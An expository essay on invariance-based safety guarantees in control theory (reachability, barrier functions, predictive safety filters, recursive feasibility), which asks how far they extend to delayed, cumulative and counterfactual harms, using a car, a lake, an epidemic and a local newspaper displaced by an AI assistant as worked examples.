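# Delayed, indirect and socially mediated harms and the reach of invariance-based safety guarantees

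## Failure sets, invariance and recursive feasibility

In control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering machines and processes, a system is safe when a controller can keep it out of a set of unacceptable conditions for all time. Engineers can prove this for many vehicles and industrial plants, but it is much less clear how far such proofs apply when the harm is slow and happens through other people's choices. Suppose that readers in a town come to get their local news from an AI assistant, the town's newspaper loses its subscribers and closes eight years later, and nobody reports on the council any more. No single answer from the assistant did any damage, and the paper closed because of what readers, advertisers and owners chose to do. Can an engineer define that outcome as a set of states to avoid, and what would it take to prove that a safe plan today leaves a safe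 plan available tomorrow?

### The basic definitions

A *state* is a list of the variables that, together with future actions and disturbances, determine how the modelled system evolves. For a car driving straight at an obstacle, the state can be x = (p, v), where p is the distance to the obstacle and v is the speed. If the brakes were overheating, p and v would no longer be enough to determine what happens next, and the modeller would have to add the brake temperature. State augmentation adds a memory of the past to the state for the same reason.

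The *dynamics* are the rule that turns the present state into the next one:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), d(t))

Here u is the action the controller chooses from the set U of actions available to it, and d is an outside influence on the system, drawn from a set D. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, Derajić (2026) lets d stand for either a physical disturbance or the decision of another agent whom the controller does not command. In the second case, D is a *behaviour bound*, the assumed set of actions that people may take, and the guarantee must hold against all of them.

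The *failure set* F contains the states that the designer declares unacceptable. Engineers usually write it with a margin c that turns negative when something has gone wrong:

F = { x : c(x) < 0 }

For the car, the margin is simply the distance, c(x) = p.

The *reachable set* contains all the states at which the system can arrive from a starting state x₀, here within T steps:

R(T, x₀) = { x : some actions in U and disturbances in D lead from x₀ to x in at most T steps }

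One could call a system safe only if this set never touches F. That test is too strict to be of much use, since nearly any car can reach a wall if its driver steers at it. The more useful question is whether the controller can stay away from F, and for that control theory uses the idea of invariance. A set S is *forward invariant* if a trajectory that starts in it never leaves it:

x(0) ∈ S implies x(t) ∈ S for all t ≥ 0

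This is a property of a system whose controller already has a fixed rule for acting. Where the choice of action is still open, the matching notion is a *controlled invariant set*, in which some available action always keeps the state inside, whatever the allowed disturbance:

for every x in S there is a u in U such that f(x, u, d) ∈ S for every d in D

The order of "there is" and "for every" matters here because it means the controller chooses its action first and the disturbance can then depend on that choice. Derajić gives the disturbance the same advantage, letting it react to the controller's action but not anticipate it, because a guarantee that holds under this assumption also holds when the disturbance has less information.

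Last comes the *maximal safe set*, which viability theory calls the viability kernel. It contains all the states from which the controller can avoid failure for ever:

M = { x : some policy keeps x(t) outside F for all t ≥ 0, against every disturbance in D }

Every controlled invariant set that avoids F lies inside M, and M is usually smaller than the set of currently acceptable states. In *Construction of Control Barrier Functions Using Predictions with Finite Horizon*, Wiltz, Tan and Dimarogonas (2023) distinguish the two by calling a state feasible if it meets the constraint now and viable if the system can keep meeting it indefinitely.

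The car can be in a state that lies outside both F and M. A car travelling at speed v and braking at rate b needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, which is 40 m at 20 m/s and 5 m/s². If the obstacle is 30 m away, the car has not hit anything, so its state is outside F. Its state is also outside M, because even under full braking the car reaches the obstacle after two seconds, at 10 m/s. For a car that can only brake, M consists of the states with p ≥ v²/(2b), so the highest safe speed at 30 m is about 17.3 m/s. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the fundamental problem of safety-critical control is that actions that break no rule today can lead to states from which disaster is unavoidable. The paper extends these ideas to a game between an AI system and the person it talks to.

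### Three families of method

Engineers usually keep a system inside M with a *safety filter*, which checks each proposed action and replaces any after which a *fallback policy*, the course of action kept in reserve, could no longer keep the system safe. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) points out that such a filter does not depend on how actions are proposed. They can come from a planner, a neural network or a human driver. Reachability analysis, barrier functions and predictive safety filters are three ways to build such a filter.

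Reachability analysis works backwards from the failure set to find the states from which failure is unavoidable within one step, then within two, and so on. The general form of the method, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, stores the result in a value function V(x), the smallest future margin that the controller can secure against the worst disturbance. Where V is negative, failure is unavoidable. For the braking car V = p − v²/(2b), which at 30 m and 20 m/s gives 30 − 40 = −10. As the horizon (how far ahead the calculation looks) grows, the region where V is not negative shrinks towards M. A filter can then leave the controller alone while V is well above zero and take the best evasive action when V is near zero. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) explains that the filter intervenes this late because a controller that followed the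 reachability solution everywhere would never let V fall, which is needlessly cautious far from danger. Standard solvers lay a grid over the state space, so the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables, and Derajić puts the practical limit at five or six. His own method replaces the grid with a search and a neural network and handles models with up to 13 variables, but it produces a candidate for a safety function rather than a certified one.

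Barrier functions replace the backward calculation with a local test. The designer proposes a function h that is positive inside the intended safe set and zero on its edge, and then requires that some available action always satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −γh

for a chosen constant γ. The margin may shrink, but the less of it remains, the more slowly it must do so. Wiltz and colleagues prove that a function of this kind makes its set controlled invariant, and the intuition is short: a margin that loses at most a fixed fraction of itself per second approaches zero without ever crossing it. The difficulty lies in finding h. Plain distance to the obstacle fails for the car, because the brake acts on the speed at once and on the distance only later. The braking margin h = p − v²/(2b) works. With γ = 1 per second and a speed of 20 m/s, the car may coast at 60 m, must brake at 3.75 m/s² or harder at 45 m,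 and must brake fully at 40 m. Derajić names three premises for the filter: h meets the condition with the actions actually available, a permitted action exists at every moment along the way, and the set where h ≥ 0 contains no failure states. In practice engineers often soften the rule so that the filter always returns some answer, and the guarantee lapses whenever the filter uses that slack.

A predictive safety filter takes the proposed action and searches for a backup plan of finite length that starts with this action and ends in a small set already known to be safe, so it doesn't need a large safe set in advance. If it finds a plan, the action goes through. Otherwise the filter makes the smallest change that restores a backup plan, or continues with the plan it verified before. *Predictive safety filter using system level synthesis* (Leeman, Köhler and colleagues, 2022) compares the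 three families by how much design work each needs beforehand, how much computation it needs while running, and how often it interferes unnecessarily. In the paper's test on a system with two state variables, a filter that optimised its backup plan took about 66 milliseconds per decision. A filter that only checked a precomputed set took 0.03 milliseconds, but its safe set was more conservative.

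### From one safe plan to the next

Predictive filters use methods from model predictive control, in which the controller plans over a finite horizon, applies only the first action, and plans again from the state it reaches. This scheme is weak when the horizon is short.

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, is 30 m from the obstacle, and plans one second ahead. If it brakes fully for that second, it covers 17.5 m and slows to 15 m/s. It doesn't collide within the second, so the plan passes the check. But only 12.5 m remain, and a car at 15 m/s needs 225/10 = 22.5 m to stop. After another second of full braking, it reaches the obstacle at 10 m/s, and no plan can then avoid the crash.

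A longer horizon would catch this case but still miss another. A planner that looks two seconds ahead would let a car coast at 20 m/s from 45 m away, because the car would still be 5 m short of the obstacle when the plan ends. After one second, the car is 25 m away and can no longer stop in time. In *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set*, Lunardi, La Rocca and colleagues (2023) note that a sufficiently long horizon solves the problem, but that the required length is generally unknown and may be too long to compute with.

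The planner lacks *recursive feasibility*, the property that if a safe plan exists now, following it leaves a safe plan at every later step. The standard remedy is to require every plan to end in a *terminal set*, a controlled invariant set that contains no failure states, so that safety continues beyond the horizon. For a car, the simplest terminal set is standstill, but it is restrictive. With a one-second horizon and brakes of 5 m/s², the planner would have to reject any speed above 5 m/s. A larger terminal set restricts the car less, and the largest valid one is M itself, which allows the car to be moving at the end of the plan as long as it has room to stop.

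The terminal set makes the proof short. At the current step, the controller has a plan of N actions, a(0) to a(N−1), and the model predicts the states x(0) to x(N). Each action is available, no state lies in F, and x(N) lies in the terminal set. For each state x in the terminal set, the controller also has a terminal action k(x) that keeps the system in the set.

1. The controller carries out a(0). If the model is right, the system arrives at x(1), exactly as predicted.
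2. Drop a(0) from the plan. The remaining actions a(1) to a(N−1) lead from x(1) to x(N). They passed every check one step ago, and the checks have not changed.
3. This leftover plan is one action too short. It ends at x(N), which lies in the terminal set, so append the terminal action k(x(N)).
4. The appended action is available, and the state to which it leads lies in the terminal set again. The state x(N), formerly the end point, has become an intermediate state, and it lies outside F because the terminal set contains no failure states.
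5. The new plan therefore has N actions and meets every condition. A safe plan exists at the next step, and by the same argument at the step after that, and so on without end.

*Iterative State- and Control-Dependent Model Predictive Control* (2026) presents the last step as a formal induction over time. The controller may follow a better plan if it finds one, and the shifted plan only has to be available in case it doesn't. *A Step-by-step Guide on Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2025) splits the new plan into two parts for the proof. The earlier part is safe because the old plan was safe, and only the final part relies on the terminal set.

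For example, a car that plans two one-second actions at a time, with M as the terminal set, might start 65 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s. One acceptable plan is to coast and then brake, which would leave the car 27.5 m away at 15 m/s, where it needs 22.5 m to stop. After coasting for a second, the car is 45 m away. It can then keep the planned second of braking and add another, which would leave it 15 m away at 10 m/s, where it needs 10 m to stop. If it keeps replanning this way, it comes to rest 5 m short of the obstacle. If the driver asks at 45 m to coast for one more second, no plan that begins this way can end in the terminal set, so a predictive filter applies the brake instead.

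Leeman and colleagues stress that the proof does not depend on the controller's objective or on the proposed action, which makes the result attractive well beyond cars. Even if the policy behind the filter is reckless or badly trained, the safe plan still exists at every step. This independence also limits the result. As *Iterative State- and Control-Dependent Model Predictive Control* notes, recursive feasibility doesn't show that the system ever reaches its goal.

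### What the proof assumes

The argument is short because its premises do most of the work. Written out plainly, they are:

1. The state contains everything that bears on the system's future, and the controller can observe it.
2. The model predicts the next state exactly, or errs by no more than the disturbance set D allows.
3. The failure set and the set of available actions stay the same from one step to the next.
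4. A terminal set exists that contains no failure states and is controlled invariant, and the controller knows which action keeps the system inside it.
5. The controller can still carry out that action when the time comes.
6. A safe plan exists at the first step.
7. The computation finishes in time, or the controller keeps the previous plan at hand.

Each of these is a substantive requirement, even in robotics. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives the proof for an exact model and fixed constraints, and states that disturbances, estimation errors, changing constraints and unfinished computations all require further analysis.

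Engineers have made the most progress on disturbances. Leeman and colleagues require the terminal action to keep the state inside the terminal set under every disturbance within a stated bound. Instead of a fixed list of actions, they plan with a feedback rule that corrects for deviations as they occur. Shifting and appending then works as before. But the bound is hard to establish when the model is learned from data. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) confines plans to the region where several neural networks, trained on the same system, roughly agree. It assumes that within this region the networks' average error is negligible and the networks never underestimate the noise. It also assumes that a safe controller is available at the outset.

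Epidemic control is close to the subject of social harm because infections spread from person to person. *Network Epidemic Control via Model Predictive Control* (2026) proves recursive feasibility for an epidemic controller in the same way, by appending a safe input to the shifted plan, and states the premise about the model explicitly as a "consistency assumption". In practice, the controller re-estimates the spread of the disease at every step, which can invalidate the guarantee about later plans, although the step already taken remains safe. To restore recursive feasibility, the paper replaces the estimates with pessimistic upper bounds and assumes that forecast errors stay within a known limit.

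Changing constraints are a more serious problem for the proof. If the failure set changes from one step to the next, the leftover plan may fail the new checks even though it passed the old ones. Derajić shows that making each terminal set invariant by itself is not enough. Successive sets must also be compatible, and when new information shrinks the safe set, the system must already be inside the smaller set. A robot faces this problem when it rounds a corner and sees a new wall.

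The terminal set is the hardest ingredient to obtain. Lunardi and colleagues say that exact controlled invariant sets generally can't be obtained for nonlinear systems, and that the classical guarantee no longer holds if the set is only approximate. A common fix is to let plans end outside the terminal set at a heavy penalty, which keeps the controller running in the hope that the system recovers. Lunardi and colleagues instead require only that the system can return to the set within N steps of leaving it. They also add an abort routine. When planning fails, the controller follows the last good plan to its end while a second processor computes a safe route from there to a standstill. This guarantees safety if the approximate set is conservative, the second processor finishes in time, and standing still is harmless.

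Even when all seven premises hold, the result depends on three things the designer supplies. The first is the model. Suppose the road is wet and the brakes manage only 4 m/s². The car that the calculation certified as safe at 20 m/s, 45 m from the obstacle, now needs 50 m to stop and hits the obstacle at about 6 m/s. The proof is still valid, but the model used a higher braking rate than the car can reach on a wet road.

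The behaviour bound matters as soon as the system includes other people. Derajić describes schemes in which robots share the work of avoiding one another, but the guarantee requires every agent to follow the same rule, which pedestrians and human drivers don't. If the bound is narrow, the guarantee no longer applies when people act outside it. If the bound is widened to cover whatever they might do, the planner may find no permitted way forward in a dense crowd, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem.

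The choice of failure set also limits the guarantee. The car in the example avoids the obstacle ahead, but a lorry behind could still run into it when it brakes hard, because the state doesn't include the lorry and F doesn't include that collision. To cover that crash, the designer would have to think of it beforehand, add the lorry's position and speed to the state, and bound what its driver might do.

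## Harms that arrive late or build up

The newspaper in the opening example closes eight years after its readers begin to turn to the assistant. The definition of invariance covers even a harm this slow, because it applies to all future times. The usual problem with slow harms is that the modeller has omitted from the state effects that are already under way. A check on that state can then pass even when the outcome is already determined.

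### Putting the past into the state

State augmentation repairs this by adding the missing memory as extra variables. For a harm that builds up, the extra variable is a running total. If a(t) is the amount that the system adds at step t, then

z(t+1) = (1 − δ)z(t) + a(t)

where δ is the share of the total that decays in each step. The failure set contains all states with z above some limit. The next total depends only on the present total and the present action, so z qualifies as a state variable however many years of history it sums up.

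*Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions* (Kittel, Koch and colleagues, 2017) uses two such totals in a small model of the world economy. One is the excess carbon in the atmosphere, which rises with emissions and decays over about 50 years. The other is accumulated knowledge about renewable energy, which grows with renewable output and fades over a similar period. The third variable is economic output. The constraints keep excess carbon below 345 gigatonnes and output above 40 trillion dollars a year, and the standard algorithm for M (the maximal safe set, or viability kernel) treats the totals like any other variable. One region it finds is where society can stay within both limits indefinitely, but only by repeatedly curbing growth.

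For a harm that arrives late, the modeller adds a queue of pending effects, with one entry for each step of the delay. At every step the front entry takes effect, the others move up one place, and the newest action joins at the back. For a harm that works through intermediate causes, the modeller adds those causes, which in the newspaper's case might be the number of subscribers and the paper's cash reserves. A long delay alone does not prevent a harm from being modelled in these ways, but some harms cannot be, and a later section discusses them.

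### An example with a six-step delay

Suppose that a stock of some pollutant causes failure above 100. Each action adds 5 units to it, but only six steps later, and nothing drains the stock. Let s be the stock, recorded just after the system has acted, and let w₁ to w₆ be ones or zeros that show whether an action will take effect in one step, in two steps, and so on. If a is the next action, the augmented dynamics are

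s(t+1) = s(t) + 5w₁(t)

wₖ(t+1) = wₖ₊₁(t) for k = 1 to 5

w₆(t+1) = a(t)

If the stock is at 75 with all six actions pending, it will rise in steps of 5 to 105 even if the system never acts again. Failure is therefore certain while the stock is still 25 units below the limit.

A filter that looks three steps ahead predicts 90 and allows the next action. Over the next two steps it predicts 95 and then 100, and allows those actions too. It predicts 105 only once the stock has reached 90. By then it has allowed three more actions, and the stock will end at 120.

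The correct constraint is on the stock plus its pending effects:

z = s + 5(w₁ + … + w₆) ≤ 100

When a pending effect arrives, it moves from the queue into the stock and leaves z unchanged, so z changes only when the system acts, and does so immediately. If z is at most 100 and the system stops acting, z stays the same, so the set of states with z at most 100 is controlled invariant. The set contains no failure states because the stock can never exceed z. If z is above 100, the stock will exceed 100 within six steps whatever the system does. The set is therefore exactly M, and a filter can enforce it by checking only one step ahead. That filter would have blocked the sixth pending action, which raised z from 100 to 105.

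The car's braking margin works the same way, because it is the distance to the obstacle minus the distance the car will cover in any case.

A plain sum is enough here only because nothing drains the stock. If 3 units drained at every step, six effects arriving one per step would raise the stock from 75 to 87, while six arriving together in the next step would raise it to 102. The filter would then need the whole queue, including when each effect is due.

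In *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models*, Ocaña Anaya, De Lara and colleagues (2018) state that the set of states from which a controller can avoid failure for k steps always contains the set for k+1 steps, and that all of these sets contain M. A short check can therefore pass a state from which failure is already unavoidable, but it never rejects one that the controller could still save. The horizon needed depends on the system. In the paper's model of anchovy and hake off Peru, with minimum stocks and minimum catches as constraints, a one-step check is enough to find M. This result holds only if neither species declines when stocks and catches are at their minimum. The model also assumes that fishing for one species has no effect on the other within a single period.

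### A lake that tips

Phosphorus from farmland can push a clear lake into a eutrophic state, in which algae flourish and other life suffers. Alvarez, Zaleski and colleagues (2021), in *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages*, treat this as a viability problem with two state variables, the phosphorus load L that flows in and the concentration P in the water. With the parameter values of their first example, the dynamics are

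dL/dt = u

dP/dt = L − 0.7P + P⁸/(1 + P⁸)

Farmers and local authorities control only u, the rate at which the load changes, which lies between −0.09 and 0.09 in the paper's worked trajectories. The term 0.7P is the phosphorus that sinks or flows out. The last term is the phosphorus that the lake recycles from its sediment, and it rises steeply when P is near 1. The lake must stay at P ≤ 1.4, and farming needs a load of L ≥ 0.1.

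The visible threshold is 1.4, but even at the lowest permitted load, the lake recovers only if P is below about 1.09. At that value, inflow and recycling balance the losses. Above it, they exceed the losses, and the concentration climbs towards a new equilibrium of about 1.52, which is over the limit. A lake at 1.15 would still stay below the limit for about three and a half units of the model's time.

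A higher load lowers the concentration beyond which the lake cannot recover, because the load takes time to reduce. At L = 0.3, integrating the equations backwards from the balance point at the fastest permitted cut gives a last recoverable concentration of about 0.97. Alvarez and colleagues mark a state in their diagram where the lake is still clear but even the farmers' maximum effort cannot keep it clear.

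The paper then fits the model to Lake Bourget in France and imagines a committee whose four members disagree about the parameters. The set of states that every member considers safe may not itself be safe. In the paper's example of a mayor and a farmers' representative, the only action that works under the mayor's model at one state leads out of the representative's safe set. Alvarez and colleagues therefore treat the disagreement as a disturbance and look for states that remain safe under every combination of parameters in the disputed ranges.

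For a phosphorus limit of 15 micrograms per litre, they found such states. When they also let the concentration at which recycling reaches half its maximum rate vary between 26 and 27, no safe state remained. An uncertainty of four per cent in one parameter can evidently rule out a guarantee for all time. This is a serious concern for social models, whose parameters are known much less precisely.

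### Barrier functions when the action works indirectly

The lake also shows why barrier functions need adjusting for indirect effects. The obvious margin is h = 1.4 − P, but its rate of change depends on L and P, not on u. What the farmers do at a given moment therefore doesn't affect whether the barrier condition dh/dt ≥ −γh holds at that moment.

The standard remedy is to differentiate once more for every link between the action and the harm. One defines a second margin,

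h₁ = dh/dt + γh

and requires dh₁/dt ≥ −γh₁. This condition does contain u. If it always holds, h₁ stays positive, which keeps dh/dt ≥ −γh and therefore keeps h positive too. For a pure delay, such as the six-step queue, differentiating does not help, and the pending effects have to go into the margin directly, as in h = 100 − z.

Differentiating doesn't guarantee that a strong enough action is available. With γ = 1, a lake at L = 0.3 and P = 1.05 looks safe because both margins are positive (h = 0.35 and h₁ ≈ 0.19). But the condition on h₁ requires the load to fall at a rate of about 0.16, and the fastest permitted rate is 0.09. The lake is already past its point of no return. To get a valid barrier function, the designer has to build the limit on u into the margin, which amounts to finding at least part of M.

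### An epidemic with an intensive-care limit

Avram, Freddi and Goreac (2021), in *Optimal Control of a SIR Epidemic With ICU Constraints and Target Objectives*, study a delay that comes from momentum. Let s be the share of the population still susceptible to a disease and i the share infected:

ds/dt = −b·s·i

di/dt = b·s·i − 0.06i

In the paper's simulations, the authorities choose the contact rate b, from 0.16 per day without restrictions down to 0.08 under the strictest restrictions. Intensive-care capacity sets the constraint i ≤ 2%.

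Under the strictest measures, infections fall only once 0.08s is below 0.06, that is, once fewer than 75% of people are susceptible. Until then they keep rising. To find how far they rise, divide the second equation by the first, which gives di/ds = −1 + 0.75/s. It follows that i + s − 0.75 ln s stays constant while the strictest measures are in force. Infections peak at s = 0.75, and setting that peak equal to 2% gives the highest infected share from which the authorities can still respect the limit:

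i = 0.77 − s + 0.75 ln(s/0.75)

| Share still susceptible | Highest recoverable infected share |
|---|---|
| 75% or less | 2.0% |
| 80% | 1.8% |
| 85% | 1.4% |
| 90% | 0.7% |
| 94% or more | none |

The last row means that early in an epidemic of a new disease, the authorities cannot guarantee staying within the limit, however few people are infected, because even the strictest measures in the model are too weak.

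One of the paper's simulations starts with 85% of the population susceptible and 0.1% infected. The least restrictive policy does nothing until the state reaches the edge of M, then imposes the strictest measures, holds infections at the limit for a while and lifts the restrictions. According to the model's equations, the lockdown has to begin when about 1.7% are infected. Infections then keep rising for about 60 days before levelling off at the 2% limit. If the authorities waited until 1.9% were infected, the peak would be about 2.2%.

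A policy that keeps the system at the edge of M leaves no room for error. *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (De Lara, Ocaña and colleagues, 2018) makes this point about fishing, describing the largest catches that a fishery can guarantee forever as "crisis limits" that are unsuitable as targets. The later section on recursive feasibility covers how wide a margin is needed when measurement and decisions are slow.

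### How discounting hides distant failures

Where a model has too many variables for a grid, engineers often learn the value function V, the smallest future margin that the controller can secure, by reinforcement learning from sampled experience. Leaving disturbances aside, V satisfies

V(x) = min{ c(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }

The smallest margin from today on is the lower of today's margin and the smallest margin from tomorrow on. This equation is hard to learn from because it has more than one solution. Any constant below the lowest possible margin also satisfies it, so a learner that starts with a much too low estimate may never correct it.

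Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, dealt with this by introducing a discount factor β between 0 and 1:

V(x) = (1 − β)c(x) + β min{ c(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }

Each update now shrinks the gap between any two guesses to at most β times its previous size, a property called contraction, so all guesses converge to one answer. *λ-Reachability* (2026) interprets β as the probability that the episode continues another step.

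The price is that distant failures almost disappear. With β = 0.99, an event 1,000 steps away has a weight of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. A simple case shows what this does to the verdict. Suppose that the margin is +1 now and that in n steps it will drop to −1 and stay there, whatever the controller does. The true value is −1. The discounted equation gives

V = 1 − 2βⁿ

With β = 0.99, this is positive for every n of 69 or more. At 1,000 steps it is 0.9999, so the learned function gives a doomed state a nearly perfect safety score.

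How much a delay matters depends only on how many decision steps it spans. With daily decisions, the newspaper's closure is about 2,900 steps away. With monthly decisions it is 96 steps away, which is still too far for a factor of 0.99. Yearly decisions would bring it within range, but the controller could then respond only once a year.

The error isn't always in this direction. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) considers systems that must reach a target while avoiding failure. For these, the discounted solution is too cautious because it includes only some of the states from which the system can succeed, though this subset grows towards the full set as β approaches 1. That helps with tasks that end, but preserving a lake or an institution is an ongoing task.

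The usual remedy is to raise β towards 1 during training, as *λ-Reachability* describes. In the limit, the solution is the undiscounted value. For the example to come out negative at 1,000 steps, β must exceed about 0.9993. But the contraction weakens as β rises. Shrinking an initial error to 1% takes up to about 460 full updates at 0.99 and about 6,600 at 0.9993. The learner's own errors also accumulate more. If each update is off by up to 0.001, the final error can reach 0.1 at 0.99 and 1.4 at 0.9993, which is more than the margin. At β = 1 the update is no longer a contraction, so the convergence proof that the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports for factors below 1 no longer applies.

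Several papers from 2026 try to avoid this trade-off. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) constructs a discounted value that is zero on the same boundary as the undiscounted one, so discounting no longer moves the line between safe and unsafe states. *Contract2Reach* (2026) leaves out the discount and gets the contraction from how it divides time into steps.

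*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) works backwards through a bounded period and needs no discount, but it cannot detect a failure beyond that period. The paper also has an optional discount, which multiplies each future margin by a power of β. This factor is positive and preserves the margin's sign, so an inevitable failure 1,000 steps away still correctly gets a negative value. But the value is only −0.00004, and a neural network would have to be extremely accurate to distinguish it from zero.

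### What augmentation costs

Each added variable adds a dimension to the computation. The six-step queue turns one variable into seven. If actions are either on or off, the queue has only 64 possible contents, but if each of the seven variables can take 100 values, a grid over them has 10¹⁴ points. A daily queue for an eight-year delay would have about 2,900 entries. Modellers usually avoid this by replacing a long queue with a sum or a few intermediate stocks, as the lake model does, which loses some accuracy about timing.

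Alvarez and colleagues report running times that illustrate how computation grows with the number of state variables. Their Lake Bourget calculation, with two state variables and 1,000 grid points on each axis, took about 16 minutes on a laptop processor. A related problem with three state variables took about 53 minutes with only 300 points per axis. Using 1,000 points per axis would have required 37 times as many grid points.

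Gajardo, Hermosilla and Picarelli (2021), in *On the Set of Robust Sustainable Thresholds for Uncertain Control Systems*, fix the present state and compute which limits a controller can still respect from there, over a finite horizon and under every scenario considered. The result has one dimension per limit instead of one per state variable, so this approach takes less computation when only a few limits matter. A regulator can use the result to see what the present situation still allows, but someone has to repeat the calculation whenever the state changes.

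Coarse grids also tend to overestimate M. Kittel and colleagues point out that the standard algorithm approaches M from outside, so its result generally includes some states that are already lost, though fewer as the grid becomes finer.

Someone also has to measure the added variables. A system can log its own pending actions, so the queue in the example is easy to maintain. Other totals are much harder to measure. To estimate the present stock of renewable-energy knowledge, Kittel and colleagues took all the renewable energy consumed so far, halved it to allow for knowledge that had faded, and halved it again to be conservative. In the epidemic, the controller needs to know what share of the population is still susceptible, which nobody observes directly. If the authorities believe it is 85% when it is really 90%, they will treat 1.4% infected as the highest safe level, when the true level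 is half that.

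## Harms that no set of states describes

At its limit, state augmentation makes the state at time t a complete record of everything up to t, and the designer can place any set of these records in the failure set F. This covers every delay and running total in the previous section. Some harms still cannot be described by any such set, and a distinction from computer science identifies most of them.

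### Recovery that can always come later

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, describe a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of such sequences. They distinguish two kinds of property:

- *Safety*: if a run violates the property, then at some point it has already gone wrong in a way that no continuation can repair.
- *Liveness*: whatever has happened so far, some continuation still satisfies the property.

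"Never enter F" is a safety property, because a run enters F at a definite time and nothing later can undo it. If the state is the full history, every safety property also has this form. The designer can define F as the set of all histories that no continuation can repair, and a run then violates the property exactly when it enters F. The state must include memory because a safety property can depend on the order of events. RWTH Aachen's *Safety and Liveness Properties*, a set of lecture slides, reserves the word "invariant" for conditions that one can check on each state separately.

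"The institution eventually recovers" is a liveness property. Suppose the town's newspaper closed and nobody has reported on the council for thirty years. A new paper might still open in year 31. No record, however long, proves that the requirement has failed, so the designer has nothing to put in F.

The usual repair is to add a deadline. Let k count the months without a local paper, returning to zero when one opens, and let F contain all states with k > 60. F is an ordinary failure set, but avoiding it is a stricter requirement than the original, because a recovery in month 61 now counts as a failure. The designer has to choose the limit of 60, since the idea of recovery doesn't imply one. The designer also has to specify how long a recovery must last, because a paper that opens for a single month resets k.

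A weaker repair protects only the possibility of recovery. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. In "the newspaper's archive survives, and a successor eventually opens", the first half is a safety property and the second is a liveness property. A safety filter can protect the archive, but the archive could survive forever without anyone founding a new newspaper.

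Proving the liveness half takes a different kind of argument, based on a quantity that falls at every step and cannot fall forever. For example, a court with a backlog of 600 cases that closes ten more cases a month than it receives will clear the backlog in 60 months, so the argument also gives a deadline. When a newspaper closes, it is hard to think of any quantity that must fall each month until someone starts another.

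### Worse than it would have been

Many harms are comparative, meaning that they leave someone worse off than they would otherwise have been. Suppose the newspaper is still open. It had 8,000 subscribers when the assistant arrived, and eight years later it has 4,000. If it would have lost 5% of its subscribers a year without the assistant, it would now have about 5,310, so the owner has about 1,310 fewer subscribers because of the assistant. If it would have lost 10% a year, it would now have about 3,440, so the owner has about 560 more because of the assistant.

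Both cases have the same end state and the same eight-year record. No failure set can separate the harm from the benefit, because the cases differ only in something that never happened.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define the harm of an action by comparison with a *default action*. For an action a in context x that led to outcome y, the harm is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y\* | a, x, y) · max{ 0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y) }

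Here ā is the default action, y\* is an outcome it might have produced, and U is the affected person's utility. The sum runs over all possible y\*, with each term weighted by the probability of that y\* given what actually happened. The formula for benefit is the same with the two utilities swapped. If the owner's utility is the number of subscribers and the default is a town without the assistant, the harm is 1,310 in the first case and 0 in the second.

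Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. A second cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive. Compared with no treatment, the first has an expected harm of 0. The second has an expected harm of 0.1, because half of the patients it kills would have recovered without treatment.

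Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a *default utility* d instead. An action harms a person if the outcome is worse for them than d and if taking that action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. Suppose the paper would have kept 5,310 subscribers. The assistant has harmed the owner if the default is 5,000, but has merely failed to benefit him if it is 3,500. The choice of default can reverse the verdict even when the causal facts are identical. In their example, leaving no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one.

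The word "caused" matters when the same outcome would have happened anyway. Suppose a man dies of a heart attack, and a moment later a cannonball hits him that would have killed him. Simply comparing what happened with what would have happened without the heart attack wrongly shows no harm, because he would have died either way. Beckers and colleagues hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him, so the heart attack counts as the cause of his death. By the same reasoning, an assistant that ruins a newspaper a month before a rival would have done so still harms it.

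The two groups disagree about the defaults. Beckers and colleagues object that if clinical guidelines are the default action, a doctor who follows them and triggers a rare, severe allergy has done no harm under Richens and colleagues' definition. Richens and colleagues reply that using a default utility labels some harmless actions as harmful, and that the computation is intractable for all but simple causal models. For a safety guarantee, a default action has the advantage that an engineer can simulate it, whereas someone has to choose the number for a default utility.

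Richens and colleagues prove that a designer cannot avoid the comparison by choosing an objective that penalises bad outcomes more cleverly. If an objective depends only on the context, the action and the outcome, then under mild conditions on the person's preferences, there is some change in how outcomes arise that makes the best-scoring policy needlessly harmful, meaning that another action would have been at least as good on average with less harm. The theorem does not cover constraints, but a failure set defined on outcomes relies on the same limited information.

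The best available repair is a *baseline model*. The designer runs a second copy of the model, with state b, in which the system always takes the default action and the outside influences d are the same:

b(t+1) = f(b(t), ū, d(t))

F = { (x, b) : U(b) − U(x) > m }

where x is the actual state, ū is the default action and m is the tolerated loss. The pair (x, b) is an ordinary state, so comparative harm becomes a failure set again. A safe plan exists at the start, since a system that takes the default action from the outset keeps the copies identical. Once they have drifted apart, a return to the default may not close the gap. If a lake has tipped in one copy only, the gap will keep growing for a while.

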